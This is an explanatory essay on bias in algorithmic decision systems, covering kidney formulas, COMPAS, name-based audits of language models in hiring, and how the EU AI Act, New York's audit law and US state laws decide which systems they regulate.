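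A lower estimate can start a transplant candidate's waiting time, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a cancer patient's chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations for 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. When the factor was removed, the number of patients who would be refused a drug or have its dose adjusted rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found little effect for diabetes drugs.

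### Two features against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. They also asked 400 people, recruited online, to each read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that these people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. None of these results is very impressive, since a rule that predicted no new arrest for anyone would have been right for about 53% of the Black and White defendants in ProPublica's table.

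The experiment suggests that a long questionnaire adds little to this kind of prediction. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* lists some of the questions on the COMPAS questionnaire, such as whether a defendant's parents have ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. A court using a two-feature model could skip such questions and publish the weights, so that a defendant like Loomis could check the arithmetic. But the experiment doesn't cleanly compare a simple model with a complex one, because equivant says that its risk score uses only a small part of the questionnaire.

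A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still harm one more than the other. COMPAS was right about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of White defendants, but among those who did not reoffend, it flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as likely to. Accuracy counts flagging someone who would not reoffend the same as missing someone who would, though a judge may treat those mistakes very differently.

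Chouldechova's formula also applies to the two-feature model, so it has the same conflict between equally reliable flags and equal error rates. If police watch one group more closely, its members will also have more convictions for the same behaviour. Convictions are one of the model's two features, and that feature would then share the bias in the model's target.

### How leaving things out can hurt a group

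A simple model treats people alike when a more detailed one would tell them apart. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays, so that good writers from poor schools lose a chance to show what they can do.

Suppose a college has 90 places and 200 applicants with the same exam results, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Sixty in the first group and 30 in the second have written strong essays. A student with a strong essay is worth 10 to the college, and one with a weak essay is worth 4.

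| How the college chooses | Places for the disadvantaged group | Average worth of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and holds a lottery | 50% | 6.7 |
| Ignores essays and prefers the advantaged group | 0% | 7.6 |
| Takes everyone with a strong essay | 33% | 10 |
| Takes the disadvantaged group's strong essays, then holds a lottery | 61% | 7.4 |

A college that reads the essays doesn't need to know an applicant's group, but if it stops reading them, the group helps it predict how good the unread essay is. The advantaged applicants are worth 7.6 on average and the others 5.8, so a college that wants the best students now has a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a rule lumps together applicants of different worth in this way, provided that one group has fewer strong applicants and group membership does not itself affect an applicant's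 worth.

They think something similar may explain the result of an experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers asking applicants whether they have a criminal record. After the laws took effect, racial gaps in employers' replies grew significantly. Employers who could no longer ask about records may have guessed from race who had one.

They also show that for every simple rule, there is a more complex one that improves on it. The more complex rule never admits weaker students on average or fewer people from the disadvantaged group, and for some numbers of places it does better on both counts. In the example, the last rule in the table does better than the lottery on both.

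The last rule gives credit for strong essays only to the disadvantaged group, which would often be direct discrimination. The college could avoid that by taking everyone with a strong essay, but then the disadvantaged group's share would fall from 50% to 33%. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but not that a developer will find it, that using it would be lawful, or that adding features always helps the disadvantaged group. It also assumes that the college is measuring the right thing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that when the target is wrong, as with medical costs, extra features can make the choice of patients worse.

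### What flexible models make harder

There are still good reasons to worry more about flexible models. They can combine weak proxies, as the invented lender's model did with addresses and schools. A milder form of this may happen in real lending. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a finding by Fuster and colleagues that machine learning predicted credit risk more accurately but widened the gaps between racial groups.

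Complex models are harder to read than simple ones. IEEE Spectrum points out that the rules at St George's gave the Commission for Racial Equality concrete evidence of discrimination. A rule that rejects women aged 55 or over would be just as easy to prove in court. Rotterdam's model had no single line that put migrants at a disadvantage, so researchers had to alter thousands of records and rescore them to measure its effect.

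A model's readable weights protect people only if someone reads them and objects. The race factor stayed in published kidney formulas for more than 20 years. At St George's, staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal. The COMPAS formula may be quite simple, but defendants are not allowed to see it.

A flexible model can also do more tasks. Rotterdam's model, made up of 500 decision trees, could only rank welfare recipients, whereas an employer can use one language model to score résumés, summarise them and write the rejection letters. A fault in such a model can affect all of these tasks, and a test of one task may miss problems in another.

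### Names and language models

Researchers have repeatedly tested language models with the method that Kline, Rose and Walters used on employers. Gao and colleagues made 24,024 pairs of applications, with the two in each pair identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether they would offer the applicant a phone interview.

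GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a yes to White names 2.1 percentage points more often than to Black names, about the same gap as Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, released up to April 2026, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, whereas most of the later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on either race or sex.

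Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training of the models caused the reversal, but they didn't test this, and they used only one model for the "before" side of their comparison. The averages also hide many inconsistent answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, 15% of the total. Most of those differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points, but that doesn't help an applicant who was rejected because of a name.

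Other audits differ on who benefits. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a test with more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists one audit that found an advantage for White women's names and another in which the advice was worst for Black women. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored a résumé lower when it had any name, and others scored it higher.

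Part of the disagreement comes from how models are tested. Vohra and Ravikiran, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), published their plan before testing models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, as the pain-management review reports. Asking a model to rate applicants rather than rank them changed the results about as much as the applicants' names did. An employer could therefore get reassuring results from an audit of one format but use the model in the other.

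A yes-or-no test can also miss subtler effects. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed, but the wording of the praise varied slightly, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable but did not consistently hurt any one group, so a comparison of averages might not detect it.

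Hiding names won't necessarily help. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added cultural clues to anonymised résumés, and the 18 models it tested very reliably identified ethnicity, mainly from languages spoken, and sex, mainly from hobbies and other activities. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), nine models still identified the right ethnic or cultural group about 76% of the time when the listed languages were held constant, though some did badly with the faintest clues. The German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) revealed sex much more than ethnicity. These studies show that models can recognise a group, which doesn't by itself mean that they treat it worse.

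In how they respond to names, some recent language models probably treat applicants more evenly than the St George's program did with its handwritten rules. So a more flexible system isn't always more biased. The harm still depends on how employers use the system. In an experiment with 528 people that *Linguistic Triggers* also cites, participants followed a simulated model with racial preferences up to 90% of the time.

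### What predicts harm better

The cases suggest six things to ask about before asking how sophisticated a system is. The evidence for them varies a lot.

The evidence is strongest for the choice of target. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target, the share of Black patients selected nearly doubled. This is close to a controlled experiment, but it covers only health care, and nobody has done the equivalent for hiring or policing.

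The strongest evidence that the quality of the records matters comes from proofs and simulations. Ensign and colleagues showed how patrol records can mislead the police about where crime is, and Ceccon and colleagues made models less fair by corrupting their training data. Field evidence is weaker because the organisations with the worst records usually have nothing to check them against. In Rotterdam, for example, researchers couldn't measure how much harm the skewed training data did.

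A fault that affects 1% of applicants harms ten times as many people if ten times as many apply, and any kind of model can be used on a large scale. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of America's hundred largest companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. It is less certain that sharing a vendor leaves each applicant worse off, because the pymetrics data can't fully separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of weak applications.

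The stakes of a decision determine how much harm a mistake does but don't affect how likely the mistake is. In the Netherlands, a wrong flag in Rotterdam could mean months of investigation, while parents accused in the childcare affair could have to repay years of benefits. The models accounted for only part of this difference, much of which came from the repayment rules. No study has varied the stakes and held everything else constant, but taking more care with decisions about prison than with a list of job candidates shouldn't require one.

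The evidence about people's chance to contest a decision is mostly anecdotal. The iTutorGroup applicant could expose the alleged rule because she guessed what it was and could apply again. Applicants to St George's had no such chance, and hundreds may have been denied interviews before an insider complained. The kidney corrections are better evidence that fixing a mistake can help, since Black candidates' transplant rate rose when the policy began. But a right to appeal may not be enough, because patients without old records couldn't prove what they had lost.

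Independent testing has often found harm, but there is little evidence on how often it prevents harm. Outsiders exposed most of the faults in the table, sometimes after the owners had tested their own systems and found nothing serious. That share may exaggerate the value of outsiders, because companies rarely announce faults they find and fix themselves. The kind of test also matters. Pymetrics checked its models before launch, but the results for dozens of positions still failed in use. Bommasani and colleagues could discover this only because they had the results for each position.

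## Which systems the law covers: use, definition or computing power

Legislators have to decide which systems to regulate before anyone knows which ones will do harm. They have mainly used three criteria: what an organisation uses a system for, how the system works, and how much computing power its developer used to train it. American discrimination law instead covers how an employer treated people and with what result, regardless of the tools the employer used.

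Suppose the call centre that rejected Ana moves to an EU country, where it could screen applicants in four ways. It could keep the manager's hand-set points score or the regression formula that predicts how many months an applicant will stay. It could also train a classifier on past résumés, or ask a large language model to mark each application out of ten. All four could reject Ana, but the call centre wouldn't have the same legal duties with each.

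### Regulating by use

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including for data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some high-risk systems are safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The rest have uses that appear on a list, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. The list includes recruiting workers, admitting students, judging creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and assessing the risk that a person will offend.

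All four of the call centre's systems serve a listed purpose, because the employment entry covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The admissions entry would cover what the St George's program did. Amsterdam's Smart Check would also be listed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats as high-risk a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler then takes over, because a flag can delay or prevent payment.

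Some of the other systems would fit the law's entries less well. The benefits entry covers healthcare only when a public authority, or somebody acting for one, uses the system. A private hospital's use of a score like Optum's to choose patients for extra nursing might therefore not be covered, unless the software counted as a regulated medical device. The policing entries refer to assessing people or evidence, but PredPol's software forecast where crime would happen.

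A fixed list makes it fairly clear to companies whether the law covers their systems, but it leaves gaps like these because it includes only the uses that legislators thought of. The Commission can add uses within the areas already listed. When it does, the criteria it must consider include how widely organisations use a system, how autonomously the system acts, how dependent people are on the result and how easily a bad outcome can be reversed. The complexity of the system's model is not one of the criteria.

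### Exemptions and profiling

A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk duties if it doesn't materially influence decisions and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, spotting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing for an assessment. The developer judges whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment simplified the registration requirement but kept it, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

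The exemption never covers profiling, the automatic use of personal data to evaluate traits such as someone's reliability or performance at work. Predicting how many months Ana will stay is profiling, so the call centre couldn't claim the exemption for its regression formula. It probably could for a program that only converted all the applications to the same file format.

Under the European Commission's draft, a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job.

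Having a person make the final decision doesn't take a system off the list either. A vendor in Workday's position could not avoid the EU duties just because its customers decide whom to reject.

Language models are hard to regulate by use because they have so many uses. Under the European Commission's draft general principles, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the system. If the developer has consistently excluded hiring, a call centre that still uses the model for it may take on the developer's duties.

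These guidelines are not binding. The Act required the European Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear on its website until 19 May.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to trouble with the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow.

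The law treats older systems more leniently. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that released a résumé classifier in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could avoid the duties indefinitely, while a competitor that released the same classifier in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's fraud model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

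The delay gives regulators time to settle what compliance means. Ceccon and colleagues point out that developers of high-risk systems must show sufficient efforts to find and reduce bias, but that nobody has defined how. The amendment also gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only where strictly necessary, and must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would work. This could help a European employer that wanted to estimate a model with race included and then average race out of the predictions, as Pope and Sydnor proposed. Orrick notes that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

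### Regulating by definition

A listed use triggers these duties only if the system counts as AI. The Act's definition covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system does not have to keep learning once in use. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

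The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025. The version dated July 2025 excludes "basic data processing", such as searching a customer database, in which a program follows fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. It also excludes simple predictions that a basic statistical rule could match, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

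The language model and the résumé classifier are clearly AI under this definition. The Commission gives a spam filter as its example of a system that learns from labelled data, and a classifier trained on accepted and rejected résumés works in much the same way.

The regression formula is harder to classify. A computer learned its weights from past employees' records, which sounds like AI. But the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in a passage about excluded systems, and adds that such models do not go beyond basic data processing. According to a summary in the National Law Review, traditional statistical models don't qualify as AI systems.

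The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the passage concerns only systems that speed up or improve mathematical optimisation, and that the law still covers a regression used to make decisions about people. This reading seems better, because the Commission's examples in that passage are physics simulations, such as weather models, and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, which have little in common with hiring. Lenders have also used logistic regression for decades, so excluding it would remove many ordinary credit scores from a law that lists credit scoring as high-risk. But the guidelines are ambiguous enough that a company could argue the opposite, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

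ICCL also objects to the Commission's suggestion that long use may indicate that a system is only basic data processing. How long people have used a method is weak evidence of whether it is AI, and even weaker evidence of whether it is harmless, as the kidney formulas with a race factor showed.

The call centre probably couldn't avoid the law by fitting a regression once and copying the weights into a spreadsheet. The Commission's definition covers how developers build a system as well as how it runs, and the learning would have happened while the company built the formula.

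### Why a points score might fall outside

The manager's hand-set points score and a program like the one at St George's have the best chance of falling outside the Act. Franglen wrote the St George's rules by hand, so an EU medical school that used the same program today could argue that people alone had defined the rules.

Franglen's program might count as AI. The Commission includes "expert systems", such as early medical-diagnosis programs built from doctors' knowledge, even though they don't learn from data, and Franglen's program also captured the judgement of experienced people. But an expert system draws conclusions by applying logical rules to facts, while a points score may only add and subtract. The case for calling the program AI would be stronger if Franglen calculated his weights statistically.

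Under this distinction, the Act can treat two systems differently even if they give every applicant the same score. Suppose two medical schools each deduct 15 points for a non-European surname. A member of staff at the first school arrived at 15 by trial and error, while a computer at the second calculated it by regression. The first school's system is much more likely to fall outside the Act.

There are reasons to limit which systems the law covers. Without a limit, a manager who sorted applicants by typing test score might need the same paperwork as a company selling a complex model. A school may also need a legal requirement to discover a penalty that nobody there chose. But a school that chose its penalty may keep using it too, as St George's did.

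A points score that the AI Act doesn't cover is still subject to other laws. Deducting points for a foreign surname would be discrimination however the school calculated the score. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the system is AI. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

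In 2018, before the Act existed, Zuiderveen Borgesius considered discrimination law and data protection law the most relevant tools, provided that authorities enforced them. He thought additional rules were probably needed too, but preferred separate rules for each sector because uses of AI vary too much for one set. The Act partly addresses that concern by listing specific uses, but it places much the same duties on a welfare office as on a recruiter.

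### Regulating by computing power

Other rules apply only to general-purpose models that took an enormous amount of computation to train. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties.

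The call centre's other systems are nowhere near this threshold. Fitting its three-feature regression to 1,000 past employees would take roughly 40,000 operations. Suppose the classifier weighs 50,000 terms, as Amazon's models did, and learns from a million résumés by going through them 100 times. At about four operations for each term on each pass, its training takes

4 × 50,000 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 operations

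The threshold is 500 billion times higher.

Some language models also fall below the threshold. By a common estimate, training a model takes six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, in its training data. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. This gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet an employer could easily use the model to screen applicants, as Gao and colleagues did in their test of names.

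Legislators did not write the computing-power threshold for hiring tools, so the threshold has not failed by leaving them out. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU's threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

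For dangers like these, computing power is a practical test because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator doesn't have to predict how customers will use the model. But it is a rough measure of what a model can do, because better methods achieve the same results with less computation. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it only one of the relevant approximations. The Commission can change the threshold and designate a model below it.

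The supplier of one of the largest models would have extra duties, but an employer that screened applicants with the model could not rely on those duties to find out whether it treated them fairly. The model would still fall under the high-risk list because it was used in hiring.

### Regulating by results

American employment discrimination law covers all four systems. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case that involved no computer, only a company's requirement of a high-school diploma and passing marks on two general tests. Congress added the principle to Title VII in 1991.

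| How the call centre screens | On the EU's list of uses? | AI under the EU definition? | Above the EU computing threshold? | Subject to US discrimination law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | Yes, if it is AI | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Regression formula | Yes, if it is AI | Probably, but disputed | No | Yes |
| Résumé classifier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Only the largest models | Yes |

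A law based on results doesn't become outdated when the technology changes, and nobody can avoid it by choosing a simpler tool. But it usually works only after people have lost jobs. A rejected applicant rarely knows that a score was involved, let alone how other applicants fared. Employers complain that they can't know in advance which tools are safe to use under such a law. The EU's approach at least requires a developer to examine its system before selling it.

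The American approach also depends on who enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds. The June 2026 legal opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, and the plan to rescind them, continued this policy.

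Applicants can still sue under Title VII, as Mobley did, but they have to find lawyers, experts and data that a federal agency could once have supplied. The change probably matters most for applicants who don't know that a system rejected them, because an agency can investigate an employer's records when no single applicant knows enough to sue.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The summary must include impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

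Whether the law applies depends on how it defines a tool as well as on what the tool is used for. The city's rules cover a tool only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights, so the call centre's hand-set score would again not be covered. The tool must also play a large part in the decision. An employer that considers several factors and gives the score no more weight than any other doesn't need an audit.

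Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the small number of published audits doesn't show how many employers are breaking the law and how many have legitimately concluded that it doesn't apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had also relied mainly on complaints, but few applicants will complain about a tool they don't know exists.

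### The states

Illinois comes closer to regulating results. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for decisions such as hiring. The Illinois definition of AI describes inferring outputs in almost the same words as the EU's, so lawyers could argue there too about whether it covers the regression formula. The answer matters less in Illinois, because the state's ordinary discrimination law covers employers whatever tool they use.

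Colorado's AI law of 2024 resembles the EU's. As passed, it required developers and users of AI in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess their systems' impact. In 2025 legislators couldn't agree on changes, so they postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026. In December 2025 an executive order criticised the law by name and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The 2024 text is a useful example of the approach, but it isn't a reliable guide to employers' current duties.

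Connecticut regulated automated decisions through its privacy law. Amendments passed in 2025, effective July 2026, extended people's right to opt out of profiling used for significant automated decisions to include decisions with some human involvement. The privacy law generally excludes people acting in an employment context, so this right would do little for Ana.

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, depend least on the type of technology. They apply the state's discrimination law to any "computational process" that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. A points score would count if the company's hiring software calculated it. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. From January 2027, separate privacy rules adopted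 in 2025 will require many businesses to give people notice and a way to opt out or appeal when technology replaces human judgement in significant decisions.

The four-year record requirement may be the most useful of these rules for someone like Ana. If she sued, her lawyers could ask for every applicant's score and compare how each group had done. The rule doesn't require the call centre to prove in advance that its score is fair, which supporters of the European approach might want.
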